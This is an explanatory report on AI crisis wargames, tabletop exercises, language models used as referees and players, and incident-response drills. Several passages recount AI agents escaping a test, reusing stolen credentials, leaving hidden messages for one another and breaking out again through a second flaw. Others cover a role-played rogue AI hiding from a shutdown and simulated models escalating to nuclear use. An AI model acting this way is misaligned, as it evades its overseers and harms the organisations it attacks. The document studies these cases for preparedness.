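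In the illustrative turn, the arithmetic of the rules is enough to produce several of these patterns. Secret research strains agreements, and a team with a rival close behind loses more by being cautious. The patterns may still hold outside the game, because real companies also keep secrets and have rivals, but 43 games with similar rules are not 43 independent pieces of evidence about the world. A designer who doubted that teams would race under other rules could make research public by default, or let a team use one policy action to check a rival's laboratory, and see whether agreements last longer.

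The facilitators never saw a team delay deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although they offered that choice in almost every game. Fear of a rival is the obvious explanation. A less worrying one is that after four hours of building something, players want to see what it does, and no real person gets hurt if it goes badly. Organisers could test between these explanations by offering the choice to a team whose rivals cannot catch up for at least two turns. If that team also deploys immediately, rivalry is not the main reason. Until somebody tries this, the finding is a good warning that a group can easily dismiss a safety concern, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often a real company would do so.

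Facilitators also noticed that players with technical backgrounds paid most attention to what AI systems could do, while policy people focused on institutions. A team of engineers may therefore advance along the technology tree without considering who could stop them, and officials playing together may design a good treaty that covers the wrong technology. The 2020 version had eight players, two for each organisation, such as a company's chief executive and the head of its AI lab. An organiser could pair an official with an engineer in these roles, so that the two would have to agree on every move.

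Newcomers need help choosing among their options. Avin and colleagues found that the number of options grows so quickly as new capabilities arrive that it can overwhelm players. They also found that people get more out of the game if they already know something about AI and the settings where people make decisions about it. An official with no technical background would probably prepare better by spending half an hour with the technology tree the day before than by reading a paper on AI policy.

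The setting also affects concentration. Gruetzemacher told Axios that people in online games tend to lose interest or do their email. In-person games resumed only in 2022, so the earliest of the 43 games took place online, and some of the choices facilitators remember may have come from distracted players.

### Giving the AI a seat at the table

In Intelligence Rising, AI is mostly something the teams own, but the AI Futures Project built an exercise in which somebody plays the AI. The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about extremely fast AI progress.

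*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes one version. The scenario begins in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. Participants play the American government, the company's leadership, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when a result is truly uncertain. Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months of game time, and a session lasts three to four hours.

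This exercise assumes fast progress, so officials cannot learn from it whether such progress is likely. It does show them disagreement within a company. In the bank attack, officials hear from one engineer and may take that engineer's view as the company's. An official who watches the safety team lose an argument with the leadership will know to ask both groups for their views.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, played the AI in one session and describes it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. His first instruction was to roll some dice. The AI he played became more capable each round, including at training even more powerful AI. He saw straight away that a real superintelligence would probably have had better plans than his.

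A facilitator can handle an AI that is meant to be smarter than its player in two ways, and both have drawbacks. If the AI has to succeed with plans that a clever person can think of, the humans will beat it too easily. If the facilitator rules that its plans work because it is so intelligent, the facilitator's opinion about superintelligence determines the ending. It would help to ask the AI's player for a specific plan and adjust only the plan's odds of success, so everyone can see how much of the AI's success came from the adjustment.

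Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted to know what the rogue agents were after, but nobody in the room had an answer. When a person plays the AI, even imperfectly, officials can ask that player and then have to decide whether to believe the reply, which they cannot do in a briefing.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts a session in Washington based on *AI 2027*. Participants included well-known AI thinkers and current or former government figures. The AI went rogue openly, and governments agreed to shut it down and had all the servers unplugged, but the players still lost. Locking everything down had taken a few months, and by then a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, most of the group agreed that it would probably find a way to outmanoeuvre everybody else.

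That last judgement is a belief the players arrived with or formed on the day, and a sceptic would have ruled differently. One of the main disagreements among specialists is how much a highly capable AI could do from a handful of computers while the whole world was looking for it. The months of delay are more useful to study, because officials can examine them without settling that dispute. They can ask which step took longest, who had to sign off on it, and whether a government could take that step in advance.

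Other groups can adapt the exercise. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* describes a version about farm animals, with roles for AI labs, meat companies, campaigners and funders. Its organisers rehearsed twice, first with the original game to learn how it worked and then with a new scenario, before holding the main session of four rounds in three hours. They matched roles to participants' expertise and admitted that their starting forecast was amateur. A finance ministry that wanted to include central banks and payment companies should expect to need at least two rehearsals.

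### What the extra hours buy

| | RAND's crisis meeting | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 hours | 4 to 5 hours, or about 3 in a short version | 3 to 4 hours |
| Time covered | Two moments in one crisis | One or two years per turn in the early rules | One to three months per turn |
| What officials can see | How agencies disagree about one decision | How rivals respond to a policy over several years | How a company, its safety team and its AI behave as progress speeds up |
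| Main loss of realism | Decisions do not affect later events | A few players and numbers stand for a whole government | A person has to imitate something more intelligent than anyone |

In a strategy game, an official who bans exports sees how the other side reacts, then has to respond with fewer options left. But the game has to leave out detail. Intelligence Rising represents a government's cyber power as a number, whereas officials in RAND's exercise could argue about which agency would disconnect which network.

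Senior people may not have five hours for the game. Gruetzemacher told Axios that his team had tried hard to make it shorter and "it just doesn't work". He wanted to run it for officials in Washington, particularly in the Trump administration, because he thought it could persuade them that governments need to coordinate on AI development. A sensible division would be for ministers to do the two-hour crisis meeting and for the deputies who draft their options to play the longer game. Five hours is still short by military standards. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that full-scale wargames can last over a week and take a year to plan.

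### Who decides whether a move works

In the bank attack, suppose the group asks the company to block certain kinds of request. Somebody then has to decide whether the block stops the attackers and whether it cuts off the hospitals. Prussian officers faced the same problem in their wargames of the 1820s, and used tables and dice to settle what a cannon did to a line of infantry (Epstein, 2026, *Thumb on the scale*). By the 1870s many umpires preferred their own judgement because the tables were too slow, and both methods are still used.

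With free adjudication, the facilitator decides what happens. This is fast and can handle any idea, but the players are exploring the facilitator's beliefs. One early free-form AI game in Cambridge ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 percent, a universal basic income and a newly built artificial general intelligence. Different sources were anywhere from 25 to 75 percent confident that it was safe. The facilitator had determined the technical progress and the effects of the players' actions, so all these outcomes were invented, including the precise unemployment rate.

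Rigid adjudication uses fixed rules and data, so two groups that make the same move face the same odds. It works poorly when a player tries something the rules do not cover, which is often the most valuable moment of the day. Many games use a compromise called semi-rigid adjudication, in which the facilitator can change the result the rules give. Facilitators who change a result should explain why, since players may otherwise suspect them of protecting a planned ending.

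A method that Epstein takes from the wargame designer Mouat looks particularly useful for a group of officials and engineers. Everyone privately writes down the chance that a move will succeed, and they all reveal their numbers at once. In a group of fewer than about twenty, the facilitator uses the median, the middle number, so that one extreme view has little effect. If three officials write 20, 30 and 40 percent for the partial block and two engineers write 80 and 90, the block gets a 40 percent chance. The facilitator should then ask the engineers what they know that the officials do not, because otherwise the method lets three poorly informed people outvote two experts. The engineers may know that the company has done it before, or the officials may know that the hospitals send the same kinds of request as the attackers. The group learns more from either answer than from the roll.

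Dice keep the facilitator from choosing the ending, although somebody still has to use judgement to set the odds. Players also see that a good decision can turn out badly, but this is easy to forget when they see only one roll. If a plan with a 90 percent chance of success fails, the group may leave thinking it was a bad plan. It helps to announce the odds before the roll and to spend a few minutes in the debrief on what would have happened if the dice had fallen the other way.

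The wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, whom Epstein cites, argues that the adjudicator is the dominant player, not a neutral controller, because the adjudicator controls the reality everyone else sees. Organisers should therefore record the adjudicator's decisions and reasons as carefully as the players'. They can also rotate the job or share it among several people. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest giving it to a separate group, known as a white cell, when players might distrust the facilitator.

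### Language models as referees

A language model can adjudicate hundreds of moves without fatigue, so Epstein tested how consistent its rulings are. He used 378 moves from nine scripted games about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The roles included the AI lab, the investigators, a regulator and the next generation of AI agents.

In the original rules, a player states a move's chance of success, which is converted into a target on a twenty-sided die. A 60 percent chance gives a target of 9, because 12 of the 20 faces show 9 or more. The rules then add a bonus or penalty to the roll for the move's advantages and disadvantages. In one case, a roll of 10 plus a bonus of 2 gave 12, and the move succeeded. When Epstein let Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro set the target by itself, it set the target at 12 with no bonus, so the same roll failed.

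He then had the models rule on the same moves again, without changing any of the dice.

| Outcomes that changed when the same model ruled again | Model adjusts a target set by the rules | Model sets the target by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Replacing one model with the other changed only about three percentage points more than this, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. For an organiser who wants steady rulings, giving the model rules to start from therefore matters more than which model is used.

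The instability is hard to see in totals. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the 378 outcomes that the rules had produced, but the number of successful moves changed by only 8 because most of the reversals cancelled out. The models disagreed about as much on the reversed outcomes as on the others, and reported no uncertainty in any of their 1,511 individual judgements, so neither signal identified the doubtful rulings.

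Whether this matters depends on how many rulings support a lesson. One finding of the original exercise, that a later generation of AI agents takes up its predecessors' work, depended on 15 rulings, and the number of games supporting it changed every time Epstein had a model rule again. Another finding, that the players adopt a condition on releasing future agents, depended on 190 rulings and held in all nine games in every repeat but one, when it held in eight. Organisers can count the rulings behind a lesson in any exercise, including one with a human referee. If the main lesson of the bank attack came from a single roll on the partial block, it has little support.

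Consistent rulings can still be wrong. The players in these games claimed, on average, about a 59 percent chance of success, but the rules gave them about 74 percent once bonuses were added. Anyone who uses such rules should check whether players can improve their odds just by listing more advantages. Epstein did not compare the models with human referees, who may contradict themselves just as often.

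### Language models as players

Software can also take the role of a missing participant. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes games that the CIA and the technology investor In-Q-Tel designed for Hogan and Brennen's software, in which people play with or against simulated characters. If an organiser of the bank exercise cannot get a foreign diplomat, a model could play the neighbouring country whose hospitals use the same AI service.

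*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared expert human players with language models and found that their general behaviour overlapped considerably but their strategic preferences differed notably. Some of the simulated players' discussions were farcical. The models tested are now very old, and the paper predicted that more capable ones would hold better discussions.

Newer models have a different weakness. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports on an Arctic wargame for NATO defence attachés in which a model played Russia. Although the organisers had given it Russian priorities and institutional pressures, it still tended to behave too rationally and could underrepresent a leader's psychology or a regime's need to stay in power. Officials who practise against such an opponent may learn to expect reasonable responses from a government that will not give them. CSIS was more satisfied with Red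 Kraken, the agent it had trained on records of Chinese cyber operations. These results are compatible, because a model may copy an organisation's habits well and still fail to predict how a frightened leader would act.

In games without any people, a further problem is that the model acting as referee may influence the results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played the leaders of different nations. All of them escalated conflicts at first, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally turned to violence or nuclear weapons. Another language model generated the consequences of their actions. If it kept producing threats, it may have caused some of the escalation.

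Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that treating games played entirely by models as wargames is a category error, because wargaming is a way to study how people think under strategic conditions. Researchers can learn about the models from such games, but little about a nuclear conflict that people control. This objection is weaker for AI incidents than for nuclear war, because the behaviour of models is part of what officials need to understand in a loss of control or an attack carried out by AI agents. It still applies fully to using models to play the officials.

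League and Dawson, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, are more hopeful. They expect AI to revolutionise wargaming, but warn that models invent facts in long games and answer with great confidence. That combination is dangerous when officials cannot check a technical claim. A human expert who reads the model's moves before the players see them would catch some of the errors, but would slow the game.

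The computer scientists Mark Riedl and Glenn Matlin both worked on *Shall We Play a Game?* (2025), a review of language models in open-ended wargames. In 2026 they argued for a stricter standard, under which a game run by language models should not inform policy until it has an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, backed by evidence that outsiders can check. For a model-run version of the bank attack, it might include every ruling with its reasons, the share of outcomes that change on a second run, and a comparison between the simulated ministers and real ones. Epstein proposes that organisers publish much of this anyway.

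RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* gives a reason to be less strict. It argues that AI is valuable for mapping many possible paths through a crisis rather than for predicting which one will happen, and that software could examine millions of scenarios while a national security staff examines a handful. A wrong path does little harm if a person can review and discard it, so a team that uses a model to brainstorm injects hardly needs a safety case. But nobody can read millions of scenarios, so someone, or more likely another model, has to choose the few that reach the minister, and an auditor would want to start by checking that choice.

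## Exercises that rehearse real incident procedures

In exercises that rehearse real incident procedures, all participants play their own roles, whereas in RAND's crisis meetings a researcher can play the treasury secretary. For example, the AI company's duty engineer plays the duty engineer, and her call is answered by the same official who would answer it at night in a real incident.

Participants are checking the arrangements between their organisations. The telephone number in the playbook may belong to someone who has left. The agency's online reporting form may reject the company's records because the file is too large. The government's emergency powers may cover telephone networks but not AI services, and the company's contracts may require it to keep customers' requests confidential. Any of these faults could delay the response by an hour, and the bank attackers need only six hours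 to reach the next bank.

In a tabletop exercise, people describe what they would do, which exposes faults that somebody in the room already knows about. Drills can also reveal faults that nobody knows about, because people actually make the phone call. But drills can cause false alarms. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook an unannounced drill for a real attack and sent the whole state a missile warning, which the agency took 38 minutes to correct. Organisers should therefore start every call and message with the word "exercise" and warn control rooms beforehand.

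### CISA's two exercises

On 13 June 2024, CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry, ran it for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 AI experts attended, from companies and from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* adds that 15 companies took part and that cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

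CISA named 13 of the companies. OpenAI was the only leading AI lab among them, and several others, such as HiddenLayer and Protect AI, sell products that protect AI systems. That choice fitted the incident, in which an AI system was the target. An executive at the security company Palo Alto Networks described it as "the compromise of a critical AI system".

Participants first had to work out what counts as an AI incident. Clayton Romans, who helped lead the partnership, told CyberScoop that the system in danger might be an AI system or one that an AI had created. He also wanted companies new to this work to share a vocabulary with those CISA had worked with for years.

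Neither of Romans's cases clearly covers an AI that breaks into someone else's ordinary computers, as in the bank attack. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a set of slides from the technology investor In-Q-Tel, defines an incident more broadly, as any event in which an AI system's undesirable or unexpected behaviour causes immediate or potential harm to people or property. This includes accidents, which matter because 95 percent of the 169 publicly reported incidents that In-Q-Tel analysed in 2021 involved no attacker. That share may be lower now that AI agents can attack networks. Even under the broader definition, the bank attack might not count, because the model is doing exactly what its users asked. Night-shift staff who are unsure whether something counts as an incident may not report it, so a playbook should give examples as well as a definition.

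The exercise had three modules. CISA kept their details private at the time but later published the first scenario on its website, where other organisations can reuse it. CISA's objectives for the series show what it wanted companies and agencies to learn from each other. The second column of the table applies these objectives to the bank attack.

| What CISA wanted to find out | The same question in the bank attack |
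|---|---|
| What information about an AI incident is worth sharing | Does the agency need the attackers' requests to the model, or only the flaw they are exploiting? |
| How companies respond to an incident that develops in stages | Who decides, when another bank goes down, that closing accounts is not enough? |
| Where response plans need improvement | Does the company's plan name anyone who can approve a partial block at night? |
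| What agencies, companies and foreign partners need and can offer | Can the agency tell the company which bank computers failed, and when? |

Romans told Axios that the exercise helped CISA work out whom to call at the companies during an AI incident, and helped the companies work out whom to call in government. This is a modest result for a four-hour exercise with fifty experts, but finding the right contacts during an attack would take longer.

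There is little public evidence about what went badly. The day after the exercise, CISA published statements from executives at ten of the companies. All ten praised the exercise and none mentioned a fault in any procedures, although finding such faults is the main reason for such an exercise.

CISA held the second exercise later in 2024 in San Francisco, and the AI company Scale AI hosted it. Participants included operators of critical infrastructure that were adding AI to their systems, and the group tested a draft of the playbook. Including operators was valuable because developers can see what their models were asked to do but need operators to tell them what happened to the power station or the bank. About 150 specialists attended the two exercises in total, so the second was probably about twice the size of the first.

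### What reached the playbook

CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. According to CISA, it explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and what CISA may do with that information. The second part may be the most useful to company lawyers, who will want to know where a report goes before sending it. The playbook is also meant to raise awareness of AI risks among operators of critical infrastructure.

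CISA had already announced its plan for a playbook by the time of the first exercise, but the exercises probably affected the contents. The first exercise covered what information the two sides needed to share, which became the playbook's main subject, and the second tested a draft. CISA's statement that the scenarios "helped refine the playbook" does not identify any passage that changed. A list of the differences between the draft and the final version, with the reason for each, would show whether the exercises changed the playbook and would also help other governments write their own.

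The playbook's purpose seems to have narrowed during its development. In June 2024 CISA called it the "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook" and said it would help government, industry and foreign partners coordinate their response to incidents. The published version no longer has "Incident" in its title, and CISA presents it mainly as guidance on sharing information. The exercises may have shown that companies and agencies had to learn to share information before they could coordinate a response, or the new title may simply have been a matter of preference.

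The playbook helps companies that want to report an incident, but sharing is voluntary, so it has little effect on those that don't. CISA promised to update it regularly, which is important because it was written more than a year before AISI saw a model break into an entire simulated company network.

### When the real incident came

OpenAI and the FBI attended the 2024 exercise in Reston. Two years later, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which was not among the companies CISA had named. Hugging Face noticed the break-in using its own AI models, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026).

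Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after somebody had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI gave its own account at a security conference in August, which Willison (2026) summarises in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. In that account, OpenAI investigated internally and then asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, which is how OpenAI learned that the attacker was its own models. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had seen strange behaviour without connecting it to the attack.

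In either version, a list of government contacts would not have helped OpenAI until it knew it had something to report. None of CISA's four objectives covered noticing an incident. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal store of software packages and caused an outage. OpenAI cancelled the stolen credentials, deleted messages the agents had been leaving for one another and repaired the flaw they had used. The agents then got out through a different flaw in the same software.

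To rehearse this earlier stage, organisers could give a company's engineers an outage with an obvious technical cause, hide one or two messages between agents in the records, and see whether anyone asks what the agents were trying to do. Most engineers are good at restoring a broken service, and that habit could lead them to delete the evidence. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it is centralising and strengthening its incident response process.

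### One incident, hour by hour

The following drill returns to the first night of the bank attack. At one in the morning, the attackers have just entered the first bank and will reach the second at about seven unless somebody stops them. The facilitator supplies invented records, and the company restricts only test accounts. Everything else is real, including the telephone numbers and the need to wake people who are asleep.

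| Time | What happens | Fact that engineers and officials must agree on |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | The AI company's monitoring software flags 40 accounts that are using the model to explore a bank's network. | Is this an attack, or a security test that the bank has paid for? |
| 2:00 | The company's duty manager decides to report it and rings the cybersecurity agency. | None. The company can report a suspicion. |
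| 2:45 | The agency asks for technical facts and sends the company some of the bank's records. | Do the two sets of records describe the same attack? |
| 4:00 | The company restricts the model. | What will the restriction stop, and what will carry on? |
| 6:00 | The company and the agency prepare public statements. | Is the attack over? |

Banks hire specialists to break into their networks, and a specialist's requests to the model can look just like a criminal's. The engineer cannot tell from the company's records which kind they are. The bank could confirm in one call whether it hired the person, but the company may not have a number for the bank's night staff. The cybersecurity agency probably does, so reporting the requests before being certain may be the only way for the engineer to find out.

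The duty manager has to be willing to report early, and the drill should show whether they have the authority to do so. Brennen recommends that every organisation settle in advance who makes decisions during an AI incident and how to judge its urgency. If the manager needs a vice-president's approval first, the organisers can ask the vice-president to ignore the first two calls. The report itself can be short: what the company has seen, what it suspects and when it will call again.

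By a quarter to three the agency has confirmed that the bank did not order a test. It would be more useful to ask the company first which flaw the attackers are exploiting, because the agency can tell every other bank about it at once. A hurried request to "send everything" would keep the company's engineers busy exporting files until dawn. The agency does not need to wait for the two sets of records to match before warning the other banks, since repairing the flaw is worthwhile even if somebody else is behind this break-in.

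To close the right accounts, the engineers need to find requests made at the moment the bank's computers misbehaved. If the company records times in UTC and the bank uses local time, the engineers may search the wrong hour and pick out the account of a hospital whose security team was checking its own systems. One engineer and one official should read aloud the time of a single known event from both records before anybody relies on the rest.

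The company's records may also contain only part of the attack. In a real campaign against South Korean financial firms in 2026, a hacker from China reportedly used tools based on Chinese models to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. Curi reports that the hacker then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for help finding places to sell the data. Anthropic might have seen the attempted sale but not the theft. The agency should therefore ask early whether the attackers could be using a second model, and have other developers' phone numbers ready.

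At four o'clock the engineers still don't know how the attackers got past the model's safeguards. They have to act before they find out, because, as Brennen notes, it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong. Brennen recommends writing a short-term containment plan before the system goes into use, setting out what to do with it in the meantime. The plan for this model might let the duty manager suspend suspicious accounts but require the chief executive's approval for a full shutdown.

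The police may object even to suspending the accounts, since watching the attackers for another hour could reveal who they are, but the bank will want the attackers stopped at once. Technical facts can't settle which aim matters more, so somebody needs the authority to decide. Either way, the engineers should first copy the records in a form that a court would accept.

The most damaging misunderstanding of the night could come next, when the engineer tells the agency, "We've shut them out." The engineer means that the accounts can no longer use the model, but the programs the model has already installed on the bank's computers are still running. An official who thinks the attack has ended may tell the bank to reconnect to the payment network. The official should repeat the message back in two parts: the model has stopped helping the attackers, and the bank's network is not yet clean.

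The same ambiguity comes up again at six, when the company wants to announce that it has "contained" the incident. The agency would use that word only if no other bank were at risk. The company and the agency can publish separate statements as long as both include the same facts and the same gaps. The agency may also want to avoid mentioning the flaw until the other banks have repaired it, since attackers could learn about it from the news.

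At seven the facilitator announces whether the second bank has gone down, based on when the banks received the warning and when the restriction took effect. The restriction comes after four handovers: monitoring software to manager, manager to agency, agency back to engineers, and engineers to whoever approves the restriction. If each takes 40 minutes longer than planned, the restriction comes at 6:40 instead of 4:00. Nobody would have done anything obviously wrong, so the times of the calls may be more useful than people's memories of the night.

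### What the AI companies rehearse

AI companies also prepare for such incidents on their own. Curi reported in Axios on 9 October 2026 that leading executives were "gaming out" how voters and politicians might turn on them after a disaster. The executives work through worst cases but focus mainly on educating members of Congress. They do not expect regulation to pass soon, and they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after the first catastrophe. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

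An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed only part of the story, saying that teams at the company "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and do not treat them as inevitable, but not mentioning a political revolt. Anthropic declined to comment. The article does not describe any particular session, with players, turns or a result, so "gaming out" could mean anything from a full tabletop exercise to an informal conversation among a few executives.

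Later retellings that day made it sound more like an organised exercise. Raw Story wrote that the executives were "quietly rehearsing". *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) described the labs as conducting "Pentagon-style war games". Curi had mentioned the Pentagon only to point out that scenario planning is common and that the military has run war games for decades. Neither retelling is good evidence that the companies hold formal exercises about a revolt, though OpenAI's statement is better evidence that it holds exercises of some kind.

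Planning for the political aftermath is sensible for a company that expects to be blamed. But executives who have practised only the politics may have a statement ready and no reliable way to find out whether the attack is over. Their assumptions about government also go unchallenged. According to Curi, the planners assume that Democrats would move fast to shut down AI but struggle to do it. An official taking part in the exercise could tell them which powers a government would try first.

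Governments that rehearse alone have the opposite problem. RAND's published account of its Robot Insurgency exercise mentions nobody from an AI company, and the players wanted shutdowns without knowing who could carry them out. A proposal in Congress to require a "kill switch" for advanced AI has support from both parties and some companies, although experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system. The engineers who would have to build the switch could show legislators in an hour which models it could reach, and that it could not reach downloaded open-weight models.

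Companies and officials have good reasons to hold some sessions in private, since companies have weaknesses to protect and officials may need to discuss intelligence they cannot share. They could still compare assumptions afterwards. For example, the company might have assumed that the agency would answer within ten minutes, while the agency assumed that the company could identify the attackers' accounts within an hour. A joint session to test just those two assumptions would take a morning and disclose very little.

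### A template for ordinary organisations

Most organisations that use AI will never need to contact an intelligence agency, so they can start with a much simpler exercise. The National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026), an Australian government guide, sets out a 60-minute tabletop exercise for three to five people, with a choice of three scenarios: a chatbot that misleads customers, a recruitment tool that may discriminate, and a grant application with false citations. The group spends half the hour on timed injects. If somebody says, "We would check the policy," the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where to find it. The group finishes by choosing one to three actions on which it could realistically make progress within a few months. Unlike CISA's exercises, which tested links between organisations, this one tests whether a single organisation knows who is responsible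 for its AI. The centre also tells facilitators to steer discussion away from how the AI works. That suits a small firm whose chatbot has misled customers, but it would not work in the bank drill, where the official has to ask the engineer exactly what has stopped.

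## What the record of an exercise can and cannot show

An exercise on the bank attack produces several hours of talk, a few decisions and a notetaker's file. Organisers who want to report their findings to a government have to reduce that material to a page or two. They make choices at every step, and readers of the after-action report can see very few of those choices.

### From a remark to a finding

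The debrief comes first, while participants still remember why they acted as they did. Avin and colleagues use it to reveal what the facilitator hid during play. They also record any disagreement with how the facilitator decided the results of moves, because they want players to challenge the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. In the bank exercise, the engineer might object that the group rejected a partial block only because the facilitator made it sound slow. If that objection weren't recorded, the report would present the rejection as the group's considered view.

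Smith and colleagues explain that in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the notes on issues, capabilities and playbooks included needs that participants only implied in discussion. Analysts who had watched the sessions then decided which judgements had mattered most.

The table traces one finding, the need for secure communications. The remark and the note are invented, and the last three rows follow the published report.

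| Stage | Content | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Remark | "How do we reach the governors? It's in the phone network." | The organisers had already decided how far the AI agents had spread. |
| Note | "Telecoms compromised. Need secure comms." | The notetaker turns a question into a need. |
| Comparison | Participants raised the problem in one of the four runs. | The analysts decide whether a point from one run belongs in the report. |
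| List of capabilities | Secure communications are fifth of seven. | The analysts treat the need as something to acquire, not as a job for an existing agency. |
| Summary | "Many participants" saw a need for secure communications and backup systems. | The analysts merge two needs and describe how widely people shared them. |

Backup systems came up in all four runs but secure communications in only one, so the summary overstates the support for secure communications. The phrase "many participants" may still be accurate if most of one group agreed, but an official who reads only the summary would reasonably assume that the concern came up in most of the runs.

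Identifying implied needs depends even more on the analyst's judgement. Participants said they would have to understand the rogue AI to respond well, and Smith and colleagues inferred that the government needs a way to analyse AI models quickly. That inference is sensible, but some of those participants might have been satisfied with a phone number for the right engineer. The notetakers' headings also leave no obvious place to record that an existing arrangement worked, so the process is much better at identifying shortages than adequate provision.

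Analysts can make their choices easier to check by coding the notes: they label each remark, for example as "legal powers" or "communications", and count the labels. A second analyst then codes the same notes without seeing the first analyst's labels. Their agreement is often measured by kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) asked five people to rate how useful 31 short forecasts would have been, and their kappa was only 0.25. Analysts would probably find it harder to agree about a two-hour argument among a dozen officials. Smith and colleagues do not report a kappa.

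### Four claims that need different evidence

Readers often draw stronger conclusions from an after-action report than it can support. One session of the bank attack exercise might prompt any of these claims.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A gap exists. | No minister can lawfully order a shutdown. | One session that raises the question, then a check of the law |
| Officials would act in a certain way. | Ministers would wait until a fourth bank failed. | Many groups resembling the real decision-makers, and a comparison with real decisions |
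| A policy would work. | A power to order shutdowns would save the other banks. | Groups with and without the power, and independent evidence of how attackers would respond |
| An event is likely. | Criminals will attempt such an attack within two years. | Records of similar events, measurements of AI systems, and forecasters with a track record |

A single failure in one session can be enough to reveal a gap in a plan. Someone still has to check that the gap is real, since the players may not know the law. A government lawyer could probably do that in a day, and further runs of the exercise would add little.

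A few exercises are too little evidence for strong claims about how groups would behave in a real crisis. Suppose all four groups in a series decide to wait. Even if they were a fair sample of the groups that might face the crisis, which they rarely are, an analyst could say with 95 percent confidence only that at least 47 percent of such groups would wait.

An exercise is a poor test of whether a policy would work, because the organisers supply its effects through a prewritten second turn, a facilitator's ruling or dice. Smith and colleagues plan to run each scenario many more times before judging which policies are best. More runs would show which policies participants prefer and whether a prepared playbook helps them decide faster, but not whether the playbook would stop a rogue agent.

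An exercise cannot show how likely the attack is, because the organisers put it in every run. Goodwin and Wright explain in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* that good probabilities match how often events happen. If a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them. Nobody can check forecasts of an unprecedented event this way. People also tend to overestimate the likelihood of events they can easily picture, and an exercise makes the attack easier to picture. Goodwin and Wright conclude that organisations should either protect themselves against such events or create conditions that challenge their own thinking. An exercise can create those conditions even if nobody believes the event is probable.

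### Whether role-play predicts real decisions

In Armstrong's early experiments, role-players predicted real decisions far better than unaided experts did. These results are the main reason to think that exercises can reveal how officials would act. Avin and colleagues cite a later article by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and Armstrong for the same claim. Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, had extended the work to more conflicts and tested role-playing against stronger competitors.

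*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes role-plays of conflicts, including a real pay dispute between nurses and hospital managers. In groups of five, participants played two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Each read a description of their own role and then one of the dispute. The two sides negotiated, and if they had not settled within 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator. Each group then picked the decision closest to its own from a list of three. Eighteen of the 22 groups picked what the real parties had agreed.

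Some critics suspected that Green had chosen conflicts unsuited to game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. He brought the total to eight by adding three of the kinds that game theorists had tried to predict: a personal dispute over pay, a telecoms takeover and a 1975 quarrel between Iraq and Syria over the waters of the Euphrates.

| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | n/a | 28% |
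| Students using their own judgement | 354 | 31% |
| Game theorists | 101 | 31% |
| Students acting out the conflict | 105 | 62% |

Role-play did best in all eight conflicts, although its accuracy ranged from 29 percent for a protest by Dutch artists to 90 percent for the Euphrates conflict. The most common role-play result was correct in seven of the eight.

Acting out a conflict seems to produce more accurate forecasts than imagining it. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) asked people to think through the other side's position without meeting anyone. Naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, were right 31 percent of the time and second-year students 33 percent, while groups who acted the conflicts out were right 60 percent of the time. An official trying to imagine Beijing's reply alone is therefore a poor substitute for two teams negotiating.

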